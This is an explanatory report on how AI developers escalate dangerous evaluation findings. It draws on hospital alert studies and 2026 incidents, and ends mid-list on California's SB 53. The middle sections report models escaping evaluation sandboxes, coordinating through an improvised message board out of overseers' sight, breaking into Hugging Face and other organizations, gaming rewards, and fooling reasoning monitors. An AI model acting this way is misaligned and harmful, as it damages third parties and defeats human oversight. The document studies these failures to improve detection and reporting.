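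*Four-Year Impact of an Alert Notification System on Closed-Loop Communication* (Lacson, Prevedello and colleagues, 2014) studied an alert system for urgent radiology results at a 753-bed teaching hospital. It reviewed 9,430 reports from the year before the hospital introduced the system in January 2010 and 37,604 from the four years after. Compliance with the hospital's policy on timely communication rose from 91.3 to 95.0 percent.

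That means the share of reports that broke the policy fell by more than two-fifths, from 8.7 to 5.0 percent. The study had no comparison hospital, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. The study also measured communication, and a report could comply with the policy even if the patient's treatment was poor.

*Semiautomated System for Nonurgent, Clinically Significant Pathology Results*, a 2018 study, describes what happened when a smaller hospital adapted the software for biopsies. The process in that study worked as follows:

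1. The pathologist clicked a button while completing the report and chose a level of urgency.
2. The software paged or emailed the doctor who had ordered the biopsy.
3. If that doctor didn't acknowledge the alert, the software sent reminders to both people. For a new cancer, the reminders were weekly until the deadline and daily after it.
4. An administrator watched the list of open alerts until someone had closed each one.

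Under the old process, pathologists had to remember for themselves which doctors had not replied.

The new process did not improve compliance. Before the change, doctors documented that they knew about 98 of 107 new cancers (92%) within the 15 days that the policy allowed. Afterwards, they did so for 89 of 103 (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The main reason was probably that the pathologists sent alerts for only 15 of those 103 cancers. The department's policy called for an alert only when a cancer was unexpected, while the wider hospital network's policy covered all new cancers. The hospital also did not give pathologists regular performance reports, which had accompanied better compliance in radiology.

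When pathologists sent an alert, the median time to acknowledgement was two days, compared with six days for cancers without one. But the pathologists chose which cases to flag, and may have picked those that doctors would have followed up quickly anyway.

Reminders can't help if nobody enters the report into the system. An AI company's evaluation software could open a report automatically when a score passes a trigger, much as the computer in Palma creates a request to notify someone. Evaluators could add findings that the software missed, and would have to give a reason if they closed a report themselves.

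### Receipt without action, and action without a receipt

Hardeep Singh's research group has studied what doctors do with electronic alerts. In *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System*, Singh, Arora and colleagues (2007) examined alerts at the clinics of a veterans' hospital in Houston. The alerts covered significant unexpected findings, such as possible new cancers, while radiologists reported immediately life-threatening findings by telephone.

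Each alert appeared in a window when the doctor signed on to the medical record. Doctors could acknowledge an alert only by clicking it, but they could bypass the window. Over about 12 weeks in 2006, the system sent 1,017 alerts, and doctors failed to acknowledge 402 of them. The researchers excluded 34 of these because the patient soon entered the hospital, and investigated the other 368.

| What the researchers found | Alerts |
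|---|---|
| The record showed a response to the result | 293 |
| The patient was already receiving appropriate care for a known problem | 23 |
| The doctor knew about the result but had not recorded a response | 7 |
| The doctor did not know about the result | 40 |
| The researchers could not reach the doctor | 5 |

About four-fifths of the unacknowledged alerts had therefore led to a response. Doctors could open the report directly or hear about it from a colleague without clicking the alert. If the hospital had measured only acknowledgement, it would have greatly overestimated how many results were neglected.

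Singh and colleagues classed the last two groups in the table, 45 results in all, as lost to follow-up about four weeks after the scan. That is about 4 percent of the 1,017 alerts, which they judged to be lower than the rate in earlier studies of hospitals without comparable technology. But they did not check what happened after the 615 alerts that doctors acknowledged, so the true number of lost results could be higher.

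Some test results still got lost at the Houston hospital, even though it had several of the safeguards that an AI company might adopt. It identified the doctor who had ordered each test, assigned backups, and sent lists of unacknowledged alerts to senior managers.

In 70 of the 293 cases, the first recorded response came when the patient returned to the clinic or called to ask about the result. The people whom a model might harm can't prompt an AI company to respond in this way.

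Acknowledgement is also incomplete elsewhere. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* examined an Australian emergency department before it introduced an electronic system. Of 1,654 radiology reports for patients who had gone home, 71 percent had a documented acknowledgement. Many of the remaining 29 percent may have been normal, so that figure is not a rate of harm.

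### When a second recipient makes things worse

The Houston researchers found no clear link between lost results and the type of scan, the doctor's specialty or level of training, or whether a second person received the alert. But only 45 results were lost, so they could have missed a real link.

A later study by Singh's group, published in 2009, found that sending a result to both the doctor who ordered it and another doctor almost doubled the lack of timely follow-up, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Each doctor may have assumed that the other was dealing with it. The system in the 2007 study also allowed this, because one person's click could resolve an alert for everyone who had received it.

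The case for a backup still holds, because a backup who is called after the first person fails to answer knows that the job is now theirs, while two people who receive the same message at the same time may not know whose job it is. An AI company should therefore give each report one owner and mark everyone else's copy "for information". If the owner doesn't respond, the caller should tell the backup plainly that they now have to decide.

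### How too many alerts cause trouble

Alert fatigue may explain why some doctors bypass an alert window, but a missing click is weak evidence of it. In Houston, most of the doctors who had not clicked had still dealt with the result. They may have ignored the button because clicking it didn't help them. To find out whether people have stopped paying attention, a company would have to compare their responses to important alerts when the total number of alerts is low and when it is high.

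The trials of automated paging provide little evidence about this, because their main outcomes were response times, completed actions and adverse events. Liebow and colleagues list excessive information and the loss of backup contact details as possible harms of automated systems.

One way to limit the problem is to interrupt people only when the result is urgent. In the radiology system that Lacson and colleagues studied, 41 percent of alerts used a method that did not interrupt the doctor. That was 41,445 alerts in four years, or about 28 a day that would otherwise have been pages. The share stayed about the same throughout, which suggests radiologists did not gradually start treating everything as urgent.

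Many radiologists still work without such a system. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes a poll of 96 delegates at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. Of these, 53 percent did not sort their alerts into categories, and 45 percent had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who requested the scan. Conference delegates aren't a representative sample, but they are probably more interested in good practice than most of their colleagues.

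AI findings can be sorted this way using the severity levels set out earlier. An early warning can go by email with a reminder after a day or two, while a possible threshold crossing in a model without the required safeguards needs a telephone call and a read-back.

### A report form for an AI finding

An evaluator who wakes an executive may have only a few minutes to explain a complicated result. A short written form lets both look at the same facts during the call. The example below draws on hospital practice and uses an invented finding. The top of the form would also list the names and phone numbers of the sender, the responsible recipient and the backup.

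| Entry | Invented example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Research model K, version saved on March 3 | Pausing the wrong model |
| Result | Broke into 3 of 10 well-defended test systems; the previous version broke into none | Passing on a score that the recipient can't interpret |
| Test conditions | Safeguards switched off; software tools available; isolated network | Confusing what the model can do with what its safeguards allow |
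| Confidence | About a 40 percent chance that the model has reached the capability threshold | Hearing "cannot rule out" as "no" |
| Still unverified | Whether the training data included the solutions; whether the safeguards would have stopped the attacks | Treating a preliminary finding as settled |
| Decision requested | Pause the two runs in which model K has internet access | Learning of the danger without acting on it |
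| Deadline | 10:40 tonight, one hour after the call | Leaving the decision to the next meeting |
| Default action | The on-call engineer pauses both runs at 10:40 | Taking silence as permission to continue |

The confidence entry should contain a number, even a rough one, because different people interpret words such as "possible" and "likely" very differently. If two evaluators disagree, they can give a range. An estimate of 40 percent and a range of 15 to 60 percent are both above the 9 percent threshold from the earlier example.

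The executive can see from the "Still unverified" entry which new evidence could change the decision. This is the entry a nervous evaluator may be most tempted to leave blank, because it seems to weaken the case.

The default action needs a named person who can carry it out and who knows about it before the deadline. Otherwise the form only describes what should happen. The default is that work stops unless someone has good reason to let it continue, as with OpenAI's rule for severe monitoring alerts.

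### A read-back that catches a misunderstanding

Suppose the evaluator calls the responsible executive at 9:40 and reads out the form. The executive replies, "So model K got past our safeguards in three tests, and you want them fixed before release."

That answer repeats the model and the number correctly but contains two mistakes. The evaluator corrects the first by saying, "No, we had switched the safeguards off. We don't know yet whether they would have stopped it." The evaluator then corrects the second by saying, "I'm not asking about the release. Two runs have internet access tonight, and I need you to decide whether to pause them."

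The executive tries again: "Without safeguards, K broke into three of the ten test systems. You haven't tested it with safeguards on. I have until 10:40 to decide about the two runs with internet access, and if I do nothing, they stop." The evaluator confirms this.

The first misunderstanding would have sent engineers to repair safeguards that nobody had shown to be broken, while the two runs continued. A reply of "Got it" would have hidden the mistake, and so would repeating "three out of ten", because the executive had heard the number correctly. The evaluator learned of the mistake only because the executive said what they thought the result meant and what should happen next.

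The opposite error would also matter. If the model had broken into the systems with its safeguards on, but the executive thought they had been off, the company might leave the product available to customers, believing that its safeguards would prevent the attacks.

The report stays open after the executive orders the pause at 10:05. The on-call engineer stops the two runs and tells the evaluator, who records the pause as complete only after checking the list of active runs to make sure that neither has restarted. The unverified questions stay on the form, each with a name and a date, so that the next morning's staff know what they still have to find out before anyone restarts the runs.

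## Late and missed escalation in AI evaluations in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers found that models under test had entered other organizations' computer systems. The case with the fullest public record is from July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

### From the first sign to public disclosure

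The table follows the event log in OpenAI's August technical report. It counts days from July 11, when agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face. The last column is an inference from OpenAI's account.

| Date | What happened | Days from July 11 | Where the response broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 46 before | Missing context: incident leaders do not learn of it |
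| June 27 | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 14 before | Severity judgment |
| July 5 | Responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal server, and begin repairs | 6 before | Missing context: leaders treat it as a server problem |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | 4 before | Missing context: the message board is still unknown to leaders |
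| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 after | Detection |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing its source | 5 after | Detection: OpenAI does not suspect its own models |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation | 8 after | Slow action, more than five hours after the alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face | 9 after | None |
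| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after | None |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the behavior 55 days after its own staff first saw it. But a public statement came only two days after the July 19 alert. The company could act quickly once people understood the behavior.

Lack of authority to stop the work explains little of the delay, because responders took a server offline on July 5 and ended evaluations on July 19. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, so staff may have been unsure about this in June, but its published account doesn't describe any such doubt.

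All three security alerts came on a weekend. June 27 was a Saturday, July 5 was the Sunday after Independence Day, and the alert on Sunday, July 19 arrived at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause, and colleagues elsewhere may have been at work. Even so, companies should test their escalation plans at times such as early Sunday morning.

### What an earlier report could have changed

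The team that noticed the message board in May had the best chance to prevent the later trouble. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom, if anyone, it told. The team may have kept the observation to itself or reported it to people who didn't see why it mattered, and these two failures would need different remedies.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to his timeline, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent research model on June 11, which was 16 days after the May observation. The model could reach the same internal server and read messages that earlier models had left there, and it later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

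A prompt report in May could therefore have changed how OpenAI both trained and tested the model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that serious unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the behavior. Closing off the server before June 11 would have removed one place where the agents could communicate this way, though they might have found another.

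When a model is still in training, a delay in reporting can make the problem itself worse. This kind of harm has no close equivalent in a laboratory, where a late potassium result leaves a patient untreated for longer but does not cause the same condition in the next patient. The risk is a reason to set a short deadline for reporting unauthorized behavior, even when nothing outside the company has been affected.

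### The June 27 decision

On June 27, a security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to exploit known software flaws. They also recognized that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

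The responders had therefore identified much of what was going on. OpenAI has not published their reasons for letting the run continue. One possible explanation is that a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere can look routine once someone traces it to a test. But activity caused by a test can still go beyond the test.

OpenAI's responders also did not know that agents had obtained administrator access to the server on the evening of June 26, which let the agents control it. The responders found evidence of this only on July 5. Had they found it on June 27, they would probably have judged the alert more serious.

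The earlier formula for acting on a preliminary finding shows how certain staff had to be to let the run continue. Suppose that failing to stop a real escape would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly halting an evaluation. Staff should then halt it whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. They would have needed to be about 99 percent sure that the run was harmless, and they could hardly have been that sure about agents already moving through the network.

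OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts would have favored a pause.

On-call staff also had to decide whether to tell anyone else. They could have let the run continue and still sent a report to the people responsible for alignment and safety. A laboratory technician calls about a critical result even if the doctor may decide not to treat it. By analogy, an AI company should require a report of any unauthorized behavior, whether or not the person on call thinks the run should stop. Otherwise, if that person misjudges the severity, nobody else has the chance to correct the mistake.

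Stopping that one run might not have protected Hugging Face. Other evaluations used the same server, and OpenAI could have restarted the work within days without changing much. The events of early July suggest this was a real possibility.

### A fast repair that missed the main problem

Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents made the server unavailable. Responders opened a security incident the next day at 19:50 UTC, found signs that someone had gained full control of the server, and took it offline. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6. OpenAI also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker.

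This was good incident response by the usual measures. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, but shortly after midnight UTC on July 8 agents had reached the public internet again through a different weakness, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

The repair failed because it addressed a flaw in a server but not the larger problem, a group of agents that kept looking for flaws. Someone who had seen the May observation and the June alert would have recognized the July takeover as the third warning in six weeks.

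Rebuilding the server cleared the message board as a side effect. But OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, so investigators could probably have read the messages if they had known to look for them.

Hospitals lose information in a similar way when a patient moves to another ward, as with the patient whose potassium result stayed at the admissions unit. An AI company could reduce this risk by requiring whoever approves a restart to read every alert about that evaluation from the previous two or three months, including those that staff closed as harmless. On July 7, this review would have turned up the June 27 alert, but it would have turned up the May observation only if somebody had recorded it.

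OpenAI's two August 26 accounts differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post it writes "should have". The stronger wording fits the evidence better, at least for June 27, when responders already knew that agents were communicating outside their assigned task.

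### The victim raised the alarm first

OpenAI received no alert during the three days its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not turned them on for these evaluations.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI tools connected separate warning signs and then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company did not know which AI model was behind the attack. It improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that alerts had previously been slower at weekends.

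OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Hugging Face had already announced that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, apparently built on tools for security research. With hindsight, that description gave every company running large hacking evaluations a reason to check its own records.

The July 19 alert was connected to the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. The alert concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because the intruder had used them, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

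OpenAI acknowledged in its July 21 public disclosure (OpenAI, 2026) that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two security teams made contact. The late notice therefore did not prolong the break-in, but it left Hugging Face rebuilding its systems for about a week without knowing who had attacked it or whether the attacker would return.

OpenAI's own containment of the models took longer than the notice. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it discovered and shut down another version from the same family that was still in use despite an instruction to stop everything. A report should therefore stay open until someone has checked for missed copies.

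### Would the new monitoring have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, and the log of events makes that timing plausible. The agents first reached the public internet on July 8 and first extracted Hugging Face's information about 76.5 hours later. A monitor could have missed everything for the first 52 hours and still given a day's warning.

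Having more agents also makes it more likely that a monitor will catch at least one. Around 1,200 used the message board, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Suppose a weak monitor had a 5 percent chance of catching any one agent, and 50 agents had joined by the time a warning was needed. The chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which is optimistic because the agents were doing similar things.

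A stronger reason to doubt the claim than its timing is that, during the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior that had occurred in this incident. OpenAI does not specify how much of that improvement went into the system it now uses. If most of it did, success in a test on the same incident would be weak evidence that the system could catch a different one.

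OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught these agents too, but staff would soon have stopped reading its alerts. A more convincing test would use incidents that were not used to tune the monitor, and report how many harmless runs it flagged.

An alert reached people on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and they let the evaluation continue. The monitoring claim supports the view that OpenAI would now detect such behavior sooner, but preventing the harm would still depend on the people who receive the alert, or on the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is still building.

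### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

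Once the review began, it moved quickly:

- **Thursday, July 23:** Anthropic started the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.
- **Friday, July 24:** It identified all three incidents.
- **Monday, July 27:** It notified the affected organizations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the evaluations.
- **Thursday, July 30:** It published its findings, while still trying to reach one of the three organizations.

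The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. For an incident in April, the weekend between identification and notice added three days to a delay of about three months. Anthropic does not explain the three days, and its staff may have needed them to confirm what had happened. But one intrusion had exposed passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data, and the company could not protect itself until it knew about the intrusion.

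The main failure here was in detection, before escalation could start. The evaluations were supposed to have no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they had one, and neither company knew. The transcripts contained all of the models' actions, but Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Reviewing a random sample of transcripts is likely to miss rare incidents. If a company reviews 5 percent of its transcripts, it has a 5 percent chance of seeing an incident that occurred in a single run. One of Anthropic's incidents involved four runs, so the chance of seeing at least one of them would be about 19 percent. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published its sampling rate, and they assume that the reviewer recognizes the problem.

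The full review missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. The incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic attributes the miss to its reliance on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, which it chose because it wanted to disclose quickly.

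Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million (just under 2 percent) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first review provided, but Claude would not have seen any transcript that the initial scan missed, and less serious cases may exist.

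Because Anthropic first disclosed the incidents quickly, it also published an explanation that it later withdrew. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

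Anthropic was still right to publish early, because the affected organizations needed to know that someone had entered their systems, and Anthropic had that fact right. It could have waited to explain why the intrusion had happened, or warned more clearly that the explanation might change.

The later investigation also bears on OpenAI's confidence in monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, and the monitors missed the one that most worried Anthropic. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that conclusion. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours each, so a live monitor would have had time to intervene.

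### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Human reviewers can wrongly dismiss a correct warning from an automated check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this happened with some of the company's training environments, the tasks and scoring programs it uses in reinforcement learning. A flawed environment may reward a model for cheating, or set a problem that the model can solve only by cheating. Anthropic's monitors flagged suspect environments, but reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer.

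By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as faulty scoring or broken tasks. It reinstated each flagged environment only after fixing it.

This could be an example of alert fatigue. Reviewers who face a growing number of flags have less time for each, and if many turn out to be harmless, they may start to assume the next one is too. But Anthropic has not published how many flags its reviewers dismissed, what share of dismissals were wrong, or whether mistakes became more common as the workload grew. The reviewers may instead have found some flaws hard to recognize. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise, which would address either cause.

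In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This gives some idea of the harm that wrongly dismissed flags could cause, but it doesn't show how much harm a few of them would cause, because the experiment concentrated the flawed environments far more than ordinary training would.

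Warnings during training have also led to prompt action. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments. The people who saw the problem had an obvious remedy and knew how much training they would lose, which probably made the decision easier than it was for OpenAI's on-call staff in June.

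### Cases at Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's cyber evaluations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so safety depended on setting clear limits and watching whether the model kept to them.

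After the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Neither Axios' article nor Anthropic's account of the British incident gives the dates when staff first saw the behavior, judged it serious and told those affected. The two accounts add to the evidence that such incidents happen at more than one developer, but without these dates they can't show where escalation succeeded or failed.

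### How much outsiders could check

The public learned of these incidents because organizations looked for them and chose to disclose them. A developer that has never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report, and could look safer than Anthropic. There is also no count of the alerts that staff at these companies handled well. Because the hospital recorded every alert, the Houston researchers could estimate how many results got lost, but nobody can calculate a comparable failure rate for AI developers from a handful of published failures.

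The independent work on the OpenAI incident focused on the agents. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, so METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is strong evidence about what the agents did. But OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the May observation and the July 19 response. The review also did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

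Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most to lose chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The investigators were independent in other respects. METR took no payment for the work, and it found that OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions without disclosing it. The objection is strongest for the June 27 decision, which the public knows about only through a few sentences from OpenAI.

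*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, criticizes OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision making and safety culture. The criticism is largely fair, because the report traces the agents' movements to the minute but doesn't explain the on-call staff's advice or identify who approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI has said it is still reviewing those practices. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company, so state investigators may also learn more.

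### When an incident is also a capability finding

Almost all of these cases are evaluation incidents, so they may be a poor guide to how companies handle dangerous capability findings. An incident begins with an unexpected signal, often seen by people whose job is to keep computers running. A capability finding usually comes from evaluators who were looking for it and know which group receives their results. OpenAI's Astra finding became public the day after the company reached its conclusion, but that is only one case, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when an evaluator first became concerned.

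The Hugging Face break-in was both a security incident and evidence of capability. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced on July 28 that it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group under the *Preparedness Framework* once its review was complete. The technical report, published 29 days later, includes no decision on whether the research model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had restricted access to the model by then, so a formal decision would have changed little for it, but could have mattered for other models with similar abilities because a Critical designation calls for safeguards during development.

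A company can ask what an attack reveals about the model before it finishes reconstructing the attack. On July 20, OpenAI's responders already knew that its agents had probably entered another company's production systems. They could have sent the advisory group a preliminary capability report that day, marked as unverified, while the security team kept removing the agents' access.

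## Who outside the company must be told

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July break-in on the day it made the connection, and the public a day later. California's AI safety law required neither, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The people who can limit the damage from a dangerous model often work outside the company that built it, and most of them have no legal right to a warning.

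### Four audiences

Governments, the people or firms at risk, other developers and the public can each do something different with a warning, so they need different details.

A government can test a model against classified knowledge and warn the operators of hospitals or power grids. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the agency receiving reports needs good information security, technical skill, independence and the authority to respond. Security matters because a description of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help a thief or a rival state do the same.

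A firm at risk can cancel stolen passwords or take a server offline within hours. It needs to know exactly which accounts and machines a model reached, but seldom needs a full description of what the model can do. Telling one firm becomes risky when many others share the same weakness. Google, for example, needs the technical details to repair flaws like those Astra found in Chrome, but Chrome's users need only the update, and publishing the details before the update is out would help attackers.

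If a company warns other developers, they can check their own models for the same problem, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's public disclosure, and tell anyone those models have harmed. The warning may also reveal training methods that the company wants to keep from its rivals.

Members of the public can press for changes, and independent researchers can check a company's account. But a public warning also reaches attackers, who can learn where to look just from hearing that an attack is possible.

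These differences suggest an order, though no study has tested it. The developer should first call anyone who is being harmed, and tell the government the same day. It should tell other developers as soon as they can use the warning without spreading dangerous details. It should tell the public once the affected firms have had time to protect themselves, with a deadline set in advance because a company can always find a reason to wait.

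### Legal deadlines after an incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

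The deadlines below come from the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the AI Act.

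| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
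| New York RAISE Act | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No exact point | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
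| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | Same | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | Same | Same | 15 days |

New York's 72-hour deadline is harder to delay than California's because it starts running once a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if the company hasn't yet reached a conclusion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert about the version signed in March, calls the 72-hour deadline a departure from the California law.

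None of the deadlines in the table start when the harm begins. If the EU Code had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's five days would have started on July 20 and ended on July 25, two weeks after its agents first extracted confidential information. Even a 24-hour deadline would be too slow for a government to help contain such an attack, because the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours.

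The EU Code also requires follow-up after the first report, as closed-loop systems do in hospitals. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make lawyers less inclined to delay it.

New York has adopted another useful idea found in hospitals. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact to answer the government's questions. The act also requires the state to set up a way to report incidents, but its reporting section doesn't require anyone to be on duty at night to read the reports.

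None of the duties in the table requires a developer to notify an organization harmed by its model. Other laws may require this. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that puts the duty on the victim. The public will learn little from the state reports. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028.

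### Duties that don't depend on harm

Some reporting duties can bring a capability finding to a government before anyone is hurt. These duties apply on set dates, when a model is released, or when it reaches a certain size, so they work more like routine laboratory reports than urgent calls.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Regular schedule | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
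| New York RAISE Act | Same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Regular schedule | Every 3 months, or another schedule that the office accepts |
| Both states | New or substantially changed model | The public, with risk assessments if the developer is large | Release | By release |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model meets the systemic-risk condition, or will meet it | European Commission | Condition is met, or the developer learns that it will be | 2 weeks |
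| EU Code | New or updated safety framework | AI Office | Developer confirms the framework | 5 business days |
| EU Code | Model enters the market | AI Office | Market entry | By market entry, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU Code | Updated report on a model | AI Office | Developer confirms the update | 5 business days |

Astra shows how slow these routes can be. On California's default schedule, a developer that makes a finding the day after sending its quarterly summary could wait almost three months to report it. The law provides for written updates "as appropriate" but doesn't specify that a possible threshold crossing requires one. OpenAI voluntarily announced its finding within a day.

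The EU's two-week notice comes earlier in a model's life, but it mainly informs the Commission that a powerful model exists or is coming. It is required whether or not a test has produced a dangerous result.

The Code's safety frameworks could give regulators more warning. In each one, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. If the estimate were "early next year", the AI Office could arrange expert help in advance. The estimate may be wrong, and the Code allows developers to give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

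California requires developers to report one type of incident even if it causes no harm. A developer must report when a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, under conditions described below. This requirement covers how a model behaves, so a high score on a hacking test would not trigger it.

No provision in either table gives a developer a deadline of hours or days to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Most of the legal deadlines for AI start only after someone has been harmed. Laboratories, by contrast, call about a potassium level of 7 mmol/L because a doctor can still help the patient.

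### Why California's law did not cover the break-in

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
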